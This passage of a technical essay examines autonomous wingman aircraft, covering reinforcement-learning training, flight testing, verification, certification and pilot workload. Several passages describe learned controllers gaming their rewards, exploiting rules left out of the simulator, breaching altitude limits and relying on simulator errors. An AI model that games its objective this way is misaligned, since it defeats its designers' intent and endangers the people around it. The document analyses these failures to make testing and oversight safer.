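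The best-known example in aviation is a 2020 competition between simulated F-16s, run for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory trained its own entrants, or agents. Each new agent fought stored copies of earlier ones, and joined the store once it won often enough. The laboratory also started agents on easier tasks and moved them closer to the full fight as they improved. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a small company, Heron Systems, trained the winning agent on at least four billion examples against 102 different agents. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator.

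A wingman's network trains with a simulated lead instead of an opponent. If that lead always turns smoothly, the network can learn to depend on smooth turns, and its score will not show the weakness. Engineers would need a large collection of simulated leads, including some that break hard towards the wingman without warning.

### What the reward and the simulator leave out

The highest-scoring policy can be dangerous. Suppose each training flight lasts 120 seconds. The network earns one point for each second the aircraft is in position beside the lead, and loses 100 points for a collision, which ends the flight. A careful join-up takes 40 seconds and earns 80 points. A fast one takes 10 seconds and earns 110 points, but one time in ten the aircraft hits the lead before earning any. The fast join-up averages 0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 100, or 89 points, so training favours it.

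Raising the penalty above 190 points solves that case. But if the fast join-up hit the lead aircraft only once in a million flights, the penalty would have to be about 30 million points, and the collision would hardly ever occur in training for the network to learn from. Rewards are a reasonable way to teach good formation flying, but they are poorly suited to enforcing a one-in-a-million limit, which is one reason to use a filter for that.

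Extra rewards for intermediate steps speed up training, but DeMay and colleagues warn that they often encourage unintended behaviour. Leaving out a rule can do the same. The AlphaDogfight simulation omitted two rules that real pilots train under, which keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and restrict head-on gunshots. Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Since one of them was flown by a human, the cause was the missing rules and not something peculiar to neural networks.

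Including a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent follows it either. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents went below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. The company aimed for zero breaches in the final. When the human pilot took the last fight down towards the minimum, the agent stayed above it.

Errors in the simulator are harder to notice, because a well-trained controller uses all the performance the simulator gives it. Suppose a network learns to brake as late as possible from a closing speed of 100 feet per second, and the simulated wingman can brake at 2 g. It will start braking about 78 feet before the point where it has to stop closing. If the real aircraft manages only 1.5 g, it needs 104 feet and overshoots by 26. If the simulator had underestimated the braking, the network would have braked earlier than necessary. Training tends to produce controllers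 that rely on the more dangerous kind of error, where the simulator overstates what the aircraft can do.

The AlphaDogfight agents also had perfect information about both aircraft, whereas a wingman works from delayed and imperfect reports. If a simulator leaves out the lead aircraft's jet wash, training in it won't teach the network to avoid that wash.

Engineers can vary the aircraft's weight, the delays and the sensor errors from one training flight to the next, so that the network can't depend on any single value. This technique, called domain randomisation, works well for known uncertainties but doesn't help with effects that nobody thought to include.

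### Five stages of testing

Each kind of test misses some problems, so engineers test the controller in stages, gradually replacing simulated aircraft, sensors and people with real ones. The last column of the table lists results that should halt progress to the next stage until engineers have explained them and fixed the cause.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What should stop progress |
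|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures over millions of join-ups, including collisions | Anything missing from the models of the aircraft, sensors and lead | Any breach of the separation minimum with the filter on, or frequent corrections by the filter |
| Hardware in the loop | Late commands, overloaded computers, mismatched data formats | How the real aircraft responds in real air | A command that misses its time slot, or one that differs from the simulator's for the same inputs |
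| Flight against a simulated lead | Real handling, wind and turbulence | Jet wash, errors in sensing a real aircraft, the lead crew's reactions | A response outside the range that training covered |
| Safety pilot aboard, beside a real lead | Sensor and data-link errors, jet wash, whether the lead's pilot can predict the wingman | How the team would cope without the safety pilot | A takeover to keep the aircraft apart, or a manoeuvre that alarms the lead's crew |
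| Nobody aboard | Whether the automatic fallbacks replace the safety pilot | Rare failures, and most of what happens in combat | A fallback that doesn't work, or any unexplained loss of separation |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the real flight computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data. A network that produces an output in 5 milliseconds on a desktop computer might occasionally take 200 on a flight computer that is also running other programs. At a closing speed of 100 feet per second, two aircraft move 20 feet closer together in that time.

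Flying against a simulated lead is probably the most worthwhile of the five. The wingman is a real aircraft, but the lead is only a series of computer-generated position reports, so flying into its reported position harms nobody. Testers can repeat a join-up from many directions, make the lead turn sharply, or introduce a 400-foot position error, which would be reckless beside a real aircraft.

Testers should start the wingman far from a real lead aircraft and reduce the distance only when the measurements support it. Suppose the wingman's position along the line of flight varies with a standard deviation of 20 feet. This is tolerable 500 feet from the lead. With a 50-foot gap behind the lead's tail, the wingman would close the whole gap about 0.6% of the time if its errors followed a normal distribution. Testers should write such limits down before the flight, because a bad measurement is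 easy to explain away after a flight that ended well.

The last stage also removes the safety pilot's checks and judgement. If the uncrewed aircraft is a different type, the controller needs new training or at least new tests, and should go back to the simulator and then to a simulated lead aircraft.

### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) took learned controllers from the AlphaDogfight simulations to flights against a crewed fighter in about three years. It had planned to fly them on small drones first, but DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that it went directly to the X-62A, saving at least a year. Small drones would have kept people out of the aircraft, but they handle differently from a fighter. The choice was defensible because safety pilots aboard the X-62A could turn the controller off.

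The early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents could therefore win with turns that might have damaged a real F-16. The team added structural limits before the live flights. Col. James Valpiani, who then led the Air Force's Test Pilot School, said that the agents flew live only after simulations showed they were routinely safe.

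On the X-62A, the agents sent their commands into a protected part of the flight controls, as if they were still flying a simulated aircraft. The X-62A also had automatic "safety trips", which TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes as code that sets the allowed flight limits and helps avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft. AFRL says this design let its team change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

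The first flights matched the third stage in the table. According to AFRL, ACE and the laboratory's own programme shared 12 flights of the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents at close range, and the laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's account doesn't describe or quantify those differences. Other teams would need that information to judge how far to trust their own simulators.

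Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 over a couple of weeks in September 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, which is faster than 1,200 miles per hour at any altitude where fighters fly. The official figure is probably the combined closing speed of two jets flying towards each other at 600 miles per hour each.

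At that closing speed, the two aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. If one had suddenly turned into the other's path at that range, a safety pilot who needed two seconds to react could not have prevented a collision. Most of the protection at the closest point must therefore have come from the planned geometry and the automatic trips. The distance was four times the 500 feet that the training rules require and forty times the 50-foot gap in the Have Leash formation rules. ACE showed that an agent could manoeuvre hard near a crewed aircraft, but at distances that would barely count as formation flying.

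### Compliance with the rules, and the count of 21 flights

TWZ quotes a speaker in DARPA's video about the programme as saying that there were no violations of the training rules in the campaign. According to Kohler, the safety pilots did not use their switch during the dogfights. Defense News (2024) adds that the X-62A's two pilots, who monitored its systems and switched between agents, never had to take over flying. These facts do not show how often the automatic trips intervened. The safety pilots could have left the switch alone whether an agent needed one correction in a hundred flights or ten in each flight, although the first agent would be a much better wingman.

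The programme is usually credited with 21 test flights, but sources disagree on whether that figure includes the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents flew 21 missions *before* the dogfight phase. But the Defense Department's update, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), counts 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the month of the dogfights. Kohler also gives 21 flights "in total" for the whole effort, from installing the agents to fighting the crewed F-16. The figure almost certainly includes the dogfights, so fewer than 21 flights came before them. The official accounts don't specify how many of the 21 involved a real opponent.

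If 21 flights had been independent trials of one unchanging system, and none had needed a takeover, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights need one. The actual evidence is weaker because the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so some versions may have flown only once or twice.

The flights are better evidence about the test method than about the agents. The team showed that it could load a new learned controller into a fighter, fly it near people and return everyone safely. Hefron similarly described the aim as demonstrating that "we can safely test these AI agents". He did not claim that the flights would prove the agents safe without the trips and pilots, and they do not prove it.

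### From one test jet to a fleet

The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, and its early tests left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the omissions. The Air Force has since partly addressed the lack of real sensors. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights during the infrared-sensor tests against live targets. However, intercepting a target that isn't trying to escape doesn't show how the aircraft would perform against an uncooperative opponent.

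A second programme, VENOM, converts standard F-16s for autonomy testing. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot aboard who could switch between human and AI control. The conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. With several converted jets, testers could repeatedly fly more than one learned controller at the same time, which they cannot do with the X-62A alone.

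DARPA plans to use these aircraft in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), its programme for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. The agents in AIR must work with incomplete and uncertain information, which makes training harder but should also make it more realistic. Close-range fights had become routine for AI by September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. AIR's longer-term aim is for human pilots to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft, so its multi-aircraft flights should produce evidence more relevant to teaming than a duel does. Valpiani, who ran the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy such agents are in combat.

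Sweden instead used a production fighter. Helsing's Centaur agent first flew a Gripen E on 28 May 2025 and faced a crewed Gripen D on its third flight, six days later. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data from a supporting radar aircraft to see how the agent performed. Deliberately removing an input is good practice because it tests a failure that may not occur for months in ordinary flying.

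Saab has also developed its own agents. They had been flying on the Gripen E for about two years by November 2026, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) describes one controlling the jet autonomously in long-range combat scenarios. Saab's Peter Nilsson says the agents are ready for operational use and that the only delay is how quickly the Swedish customer can absorb them. This is the maker's judgement, and it may be right about the tasks Saab tested. But long-range combat happens at distances where an error of a few hundred feet rarely matters, so it may not be evidence about formation flying.

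AIN also reports that Saab's new computing centre can repeat a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time older hardware took to run it 1,200 times. A billion hours is over 300 times the three million accident-free hours that would demonstrate an accident rate below one per million hours. But all of those hours share the simulator's assumptions, so if it overestimates the braking, every simulated flight will contain the same error. The added computing power is useful for finding rare failures inside the model, but real flights are still necessary to find out where the model is wrong.

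### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing checks a controller's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while formal verification tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in a range. The Defense Department described ACE's compliance tests as coming "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". Some of these verification methods already work on small neural networks.

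A toy example shows how. Let *d* be the gap to the lead in hundreds of feet and *v* the closing speed in hundreds of feet per second. The network has two units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1 outputs max(0, *d*).
- Unit 2 outputs max(0, *d* − *v*).

The network's braking command, in g, is unit 1 minus unit 2. An engineer wants to prove that the network always commands at least 0.4 g of braking when the gap is 100 to 200 feet and the closing speed is 50 to 100 feet per second.

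The quick method tracks the range of each unit separately. Unit 1 lies between 1 and 2, and unit 2 between 0 and 1.5, so the braking lies between 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 g and 2 − 0 = 2 g. This range includes negative values, which would mean accelerating towards the lead, so the quick method can't prove the property. The range is too wide because the method combines the smallest gap in one unit with the largest gap in the other. The exact method takes into account that neither sum is ever negative for these inputs. The braking is then *d* − (*d* − *v*) = *v*, which lies between 0.5 and 1 g, so the property holds for every one of them.

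In a larger network, many units can be on or off depending on the input. With 300 such units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs rule out most of them in groups, but known methods still take exponentially long in the worst case.

In 2017, a Stanford team led by Guy Katz used a program called Reluplex to check networks of this size built for the version of ACAS X meant for uncrewed aircraft. Reluplex could prove, for example, that a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges. It also found inputs that violated other properties. Some checks took days. Later tools handle much larger networks, especially when the property concerns small changes around a single input.

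A correct proof about a network's commands can still miss a hazard that depends on the aircraft's path. The toy network passes the engineer's test, but a wingman that starts 200 feet away at 100 feet per second still hits the lead at about 43 feet per second, even if the lead flies straight and the wingman responds instantly. The network commands less braking as the wingman slows down and as the gap closes.

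To cover the path, engineers combine the network with a model of the aircraft and calculate, step by step, every state the pair could reach. Each time step slightly overestimates the range of possible states, so after many steps the calculated region may include a collision that could never happen. The proof also holds only for the model, and the real aircraft may respond differently. Proofs are therefore most useful for small networks, short manoeuvres and limits that engineers can write as numbers, which they cannot yet do for a requirement such as not surprising the lead's pilot.

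### Aviation standards for machine learning

Civil regulators normally assess airborne software under the DO-178C standard and expect engineers to trace the code back to written requirements. A neural network's code is a short, repetitive calculation that is easy to trace, but engineers cannot trace the value of any one of its thousands or millions of trained numbers to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Under this approach, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and measure the network's performance on data not used to train it. The paper covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more independent automation and reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025, EASA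 opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material for trustworthy AI.

Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked together since 2019 on a development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In early 2025 it was still a draft and covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they fly.

Freezing the network before flight works well enough for an autonomous wingman, but a standard focused on labelled examples doesn't suit one trained by reinforcement learning. The network learns from experience it generates in the simulator, so there is no fixed set of examples to inspect. An equivalent standard for reinforcement learning would have to treat the simulator and the reward as the training data, and require evidence that both represent the real aircraft, its sensors and the people it flies with.

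EASA's rules don't bind air forces, which approve their own aircraft, but Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping learned software out of flight-critical functions, which the Gripen E and the CCA programme both separate from mission software. Mission software can still cause a collision, because an aircraft under perfect control can fly into its lead aircraft. If a learned controller chooses the path near a crewed aircraft, engineers should grade it by the collision it could cause, even if it is classed as mission software.

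## Designing the pilot's share of the work

Besides flying their own aircraft, the pilot of the crewed lead gives each wingman its tasks, predicts what it will do, notices when it does something else, and steps in if that is dangerous. Human wingmen do much of this work by watching the lead, asking when an order is unclear, and speaking up when something looks wrong. Designers of an uncrewed wingman have to decide which of these jobs the software can take over and which stay with a pilot who may have little attention to spare.

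The Air Force doesn't consider the problem solved. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey of the service's acquisition office told a conference on 1 December that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

### Commanding by manoeuvre or by task

A pilot can give a wingman a manoeuvre order, such as "turn to a heading of 270 degrees and climb to 25,000 feet", or a task order, such as "patrol this area". With a task order, the mission autonomy chooses the turns. Manoeuvre orders make a wingman easy to predict, because the pilot chooses its movements, but they take much more attention. Suppose a manoeuvre order takes 4 seconds to give and the wingman needs a new one every 15 seconds. One wingman then uses 27% of the pilot's time, and four would use 107%. If a task order takes 15 seconds to give but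 lasts five minutes, each wingman uses 5% and four use 20%.

The CCA programme relies on task orders for this reason, but they make the wingman less predictable. A pilot who orders a patrol doesn't know which way the wingman will turn at the end of each leg. Designers can restore some predictability by fixing parts of each task in advance, such as by making the wingman always turn away from the lead. Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, recommends modelling the software on human formations, whose procedures pilots already know.

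Penney also wants pilots to be able to tighten or loosen their control during a mission, especially when they are busy or confused. Loosening control suits a busy pilot, but a pilot whom a wingman has just surprised will want to tighten it and will have no extra time to do so. A few one-touch manoeuvre orders, such as "move out to 2,000 feet", would probably help that pilot more than a full set of manual controls.

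### How many wingmen one pilot can direct

Trevithick reports that the Air Force's current figure for wingmen per pilot is unclear and that past proposals range from three to eight. Penney cites industry studies that suggest six or seven as a way to put more aircraft into a fight, not as a measure of how many a pilot can keep track of.

A simple calculation shows why no single number will do. If a pilot can spare a share *s* of their time for wingmen, and each wingman needs an order that takes *c* seconds every *T* seconds, the pilot can direct at most

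*N* = *sT*/*c*

wingmen. The inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Time to spare | Order needed every | Time per order | Wingmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre orders | 25% | 15 s | 4 s | 0.9 |
| Task orders on a quiet patrol | 25% | 300 s | 15 s | 5 |
| Task orders in a fight | 25% | 60 s | 15 s | 1 |
| Task orders in a fight, with the lead under attack | 10% | 60 s | 15 s | 0.4 |

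A pilot who easily manages five wingmen on the way to a fight may be unable to manage even one once the fighting starts. The pilot's average workload also doesn't show how often several wingmen need attention at once. If four wingmen each need attention 5% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once 1.4% of the time. If each needs attention 25% of the time, that rises to 26%. Shared software faults would make these overlaps more common.

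Experiments give only rough support for any particular limit. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots, averaging 2,265 flight hours, used touchscreens in a single-seat attack helicopter simulator to assign 44 tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. They did not have to fly the helicopter. They occasionally received a message to look at a particular drone on the map, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it.

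| Drones | Median time to find one | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that awareness appeared to fall with more than two. The data are too limited to settle the question. None of the differences is statistically significant, pilots found one of four drones almost as quickly as one of two, and the times varied nearly as much with two drones as with seven. Shillig and colleagues attribute the slowest responses with two drones to insufficient training, which is plausible but hard to check with five pilots.

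The pilots' mistakes are more useful to a designer than their times. A pilot who had lost track of a drone often looked first at a different one, usually the one they had dealt with most recently. In a fighter, the same mistake could lead a pilot to order the wrong wingman to break away.

People can nominally supervise far more vehicles than this. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for managing such teams, cites field studies in which one person, who was not also flying an aircraft, supervised 100 robots of different kinds. That person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

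A sensible design would set the limit on wingmen per pilot by phase of flight and plan where the surplus wingmen go when a fight begins. They could return to the ground operator, pass to another fighter or hold in a safe area. A second crew member could also share the work. The U.S. Marine Corps describes a UH-1Y helicopter acting as a flying command post and directing a drone to its target, and two pilots in such a helicopter can divide the flying and the directing. The F-22, which will be the first fighter to direct CCAs, has one seat, so its pilot cannot share the work this way.

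### The F-22 and YFQ-44A demonstration

On the first flight of this kind, in early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives". D'Urso reports that the drone's mission autonomy turned them into dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Anduril had already tested the link with software alone, then with hardware on the ground, then on the aircraft.

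The pilot probably gave the orders on a tablet, as in the MQ-20 tests. In those tests, the tablet worked with a computing module called GRACE, which makes it easier to add new software to the fighter, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026) lists the 412th Test Wing, a test and evaluation squadron, a software engineering group and the Experimental Operations Unit among the organisations that took part in the October test. An ordinary squadron pilot would have less specialist help close by.

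The flight showed that a pilot could send an order from the cockpit to the drone and that the drone's software could act on it in the air. But a flight with one wingman can't test whether a pilot would confuse one wingman with another, or how the pilot would choose which to deal with first. A flight in which the wingman carries out its orders also can't measure how quickly a pilot notices an error. To measure that, testers would have to make a wingman deviate from the pilot's orders, at a safe distance and without warning, and time the pilot's reaction.

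TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* reports that the Marine Corps, which is developing its own wingman drones, still considers flying them close to crewed aircraft without collisions a major challenge.

### Noticing a failure and taking over

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues describe a 2024 Georgia Tech experiment that tested what happens when a busy person relies on automatic avoidance and it fails. In a simulator cabin, 28 participants with an average age of 23 each played an analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft flown by software. They had to identify ships along a coast while the aircraft stayed out of range of the armed ones.

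The simpler version of the software flew a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to redirect it around the armed ships. The other version avoided the ships itself using control barrier functions, the method behind the safety filters described earlier. Participants used both versions with few ships and with many.

When there were many ships, automatic avoidance led to less damage and more consistent results than the simpler version. The middle half of participants' scores spanned 0.057 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.163 for the simpler version. But participants knew less about their surroundings. Afterwards, 44.4% passed a question about the situation, compared with 70.3% with the simpler version. When there were few ships, the two versions did not differ.

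A few times, there were so many ships that the filter could find no safe command. The software gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into the range of an armed ship. Participants who didn't redirect it took damage, which Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute to relying too much on the automation. Eye tracking would not have identified these participants, because participants looked at the control screen just as much with automatic avoidance as without it.

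The fall in awareness is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the questions differed between versions. One example question from the simpler version was how many red targets had appeared, and an answer that was off by one counted as correct. An example from the automatic version was which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, which may be harder to remember. The missed failures are stronger evidence, although there were only a handful. Fighter pilots are far better trained than these participants, but they also have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

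Even an alert pilot needs time to see that something is wrong, work out which wingman is responsible, choose a response and give the order. The separation formula can be turned round to show how much time there is:

*t* = (*d* − *e* − *v*²/(2*a*))/*v*

Here *d* is the gap between the two aircraft. The table uses the earlier values of 30 feet for the position error *e* and 2 g for the relative braking *a*.

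| Gap | Closing speed *v* | Time left before braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ft | 100 ft/s | 0.9 s |
| 500 ft | 100 ft/s | 3.9 s |
| 200 ft | 10 ft/s | 16.9 s |
| 2,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 18.9 s |
| 5,000 ft | 300 ft/s | 14.2 s |

The data link and the wingman's response also have to fit into that time. Shillig's pilots typically took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds just to find a drone on the map after a message told them which one to look for. The pilot is too slow to meet the five seconds that TCAS allows in the first two rows of the table, and has a reasonable chance of meeting it in the other three.

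The pilot's quickest response is often to move their own aircraft, which needs no tablet or data link. This only works if the pilot has room to move, so planners could require every wingman to leave one direction clear, such as up and to the left. That would also address part of the blocked-escape hazard from the Have Leash analysis.

### What the display must show

A pilot with only four seconds cannot read four pages of status information, so the display should show each wingman's current task, its next movement and who is commanding it. Everything else should be available with one touch. Cropsey compares the goal to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

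The Georgia Tech participants often complained that the aircraft didn't turn when they told it to. It could not turn instantly, but the display drew straight lines to the next point. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curved path that the aircraft will fly. Showing that path matters more in formation, where the aircraft could swing towards the lead during a turn that ends in a safe position.

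Two participants saw intentions in the software's movements and thought it was making suggestions. A fighter pilot could misread a safety filter's corrections in the same way, so the display should show when the filter is changing a command. It should also sound an alarm when the filter has no safe command left, because the pilot's help is most valuable then. These indications should come from whatever is actually controlling the aircraft, to avoid repeating the XQ-58A's misleading "autonomy mode" label.

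Pilots tend to go back to the wingman they handled last, so the interface should show the name and position of the selected aircraft before it sends an order. The extra second is acceptable for a patrol order but not in an emergency. For emergencies, the pilot could instead have a button that sends every wingman away, as long as each has its own direction and they don't turn into one another.

A tablet also draws the pilot's eyes down into the cockpit. Shillig and colleagues propose testing voice commands and having drones announce their arrival aloud. Both would leave the eyes free but compete with the radio calls a fighter pilot already has to follow.

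### Trust that is too high or too low

A pilot's trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the wingman is at the current task. A pilot who trusts the wingman too much stops checking it, while one who trusts it too little corrects every turn and spends as much time on it as commanding it by manoeuvre would take.

The Georgia Tech participants trusted the filter less after it failed, and some learned its limits by taking damage. Most made a reasonable distinction, saying they would let such software handle general navigation in real life but would be reluctant to trust it close to enemy ships.

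*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment with 13 experienced fighter pilots, led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory. In a cockpit simulator, the pilots watched four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one CCA to strike a ground target. One CCA was faulty in four of the six scenarios. The faulty CCA increased the pilots' workload, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly.

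Keeping trust in the others makes sense if the faulty aircraft has a damaged sensor. But if all four run the same mission autonomy and the fault is in the software, an error by one is evidence against all of them, and the pilot should trust the others less. The display therefore needs to show the pilot which kind of fault occurred, if the aircraft can identify it. With only 13 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest fall in trust, and Lyons called for it to be repeated.

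The same pilots reported less workload when they trusted the aircraft more. Lower workload is a poor reason to encourage trust, because a pilot who has stopped checking the aircraft also has less to do.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested trust in a wingman's advice. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences. The tablet gave each possible target a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Some scores were misleading. Participants could check the readings from individual CCAs, and in some missions they also had to steer around hostile boats. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, and Scielzo and Lin conclude that these ratings are a valid measure of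 trust.

The study's design makes it difficult to separate the effects of bad advice from those of heavy workload. The hostile boats appeared in the only mission where every score was accurate, but not in the only one where every score was wrong. The rating would also be hard to use in combat, because the tablet prompted participants who hadn't answered after 45 seconds. A wrist sensor would avoid this problem, but the study lost much of its sensor data because of the simulator's metal shell.

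*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports an experiment that took a different approach and directed the pilot's attention. Participants did combat tasks during live air combat manoeuvres, in a real aircraft that a simulated autonomous agent appeared to be flying. A system that helped them divide their attention improved their performance and reduced their workload. It also increased their trust, which is an improvement only if the agent deserved it. The results are promising because real manoeuvres put strain on a pilot that most simulators cannot. However, the participants were monitoring the aircraft they sat in and could feel it moving, whereas pilots cannot feel the movements of a wingman.

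### Who decides when they disagree

A ground operator and a fighter pilot may want the same autonomous wingman to do different things. The simplest rule for assigning its tasks is that exactly one of them has command at any time, and command passes only when the other acknowledges the handover. This rule removes most of the gaps and overlaps in authority that a hazard analysis finds.

In an emergency, the ground operator should be able to move a wingman without asking for command first, for example if the pilot has told it to stay on patrol and the operator sees an airliner approaching. In fighter training, anyone can call a halt to the exercise, and the same principle would work here. But the operator should be able to order only a breakaway that the pilot already knows, because a manoeuvre the operator chose freely could send the wingman up through the lead's altitude.

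The pilot and the software can also disagree. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of an air taxi team made up of a pilot and a software copilot. The model treated the pilot, the software and the sensors as components, each with expected behaviour. A program then checked whether the team would meet its safety requirements if every component behaved as expected.

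In an example from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable. The software detects that this position differs from the readings of two other sensors and alerts the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. One requirement is that the software must not switch to another sensor if the pilot disagrees. The researchers proved that their model meets this requirement.

The proof guarantees the pilot's authority, so it holds even when the pilot is wrong and the aircraft continues with a bad position. It also assumes that the pilot answers. The team deferred late and missing answers to future work, which leaves a large gap for a wingman. Suppose a wingman is 400 feet from its lead and closing at 100 feet per second, and the proof assumes that the pilot responds within two seconds. The wingman needs 308 feet to stop closing, which is less than the 400 available, so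 the proof succeeds. If the pilot takes four seconds, the wingman needs 508 feet, which is more than it has, and the proof no longer applies.

An autonomous wingman that is uncertain of its lead's position should stop closing the distance before asking the pilot. It should ask before taking an action that is hard to undo, such as leaving its assigned area, if waiting is safe. Every question needs a time limit and a default action in case the pilot doesn't answer.

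Answering questions also adds to the pilot's workload, as do frequent changes of plan by the software, according to research cited in the review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). Designers should include the time spent on answers in the formula for the number of wingmen, because it leaves the pilot less time to give orders.

### Whether the pilot can be the main safeguard

Many people find an autonomous wingman acceptable only if a person can step in. Penney argues that pilots need assured control and that the wingman should defer to its lead as a human wingman would. The best argument for this view is that people can recognise dangers the designers left out, such as a blocked escape route.

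Safety pilots were ready to switch off the agents throughout the X-62A flights, but this is weak evidence for relying on the lead's pilot to step in. A safety pilot sits in the aircraft under test, with direct access to its controls, and their main job is to watch it. The lead's pilot has to notice a problem from another aircraft, while doing other work, and send an order over a data link.

A busy pilot can still be a safeguard for decisions that allow half a minute, because the pilot may know things that the software doesn't. The objection that these aircraft fly too fast for this is right about collisions in close formation, where there may be less than a second to act.

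| Decision | Time usually available | Who should make it | What happens if the pilot doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision in close formation | Under 5 seconds | Software, without asking | The wingman moves away |
| Clearing the lead's escape route | Several seconds or more | The pilot | The wingman still keeps the reserved direction clear |
| Moving closer to the lead | Tens of seconds | The pilot | The wingman stays where it is |
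| Changing task or entering new airspace | A minute or more | Whoever has command | The wingman continues its old task within its old limits |
| Firing a weapon | Varies | A person | The wingman doesn't fire |

The division of work also affects the safety calculations. If engineers assume that the pilot will catch nine out of ten dangerous manoeuvres, the calculated collision rate falls to a tenth. If pilots catch only three out of ten, the true rate is seven times the calculated rate. In *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues still list people's ability to handle unforeseen dangers in such teams as a subject that needs research. Until someone measures how often a fighter pilot catches a wingman's errors during a realistic mission, engineers should assume that the pilot prevents no collisions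 in close formation.

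## Planning for lost links, jammed navigation and failed sensors

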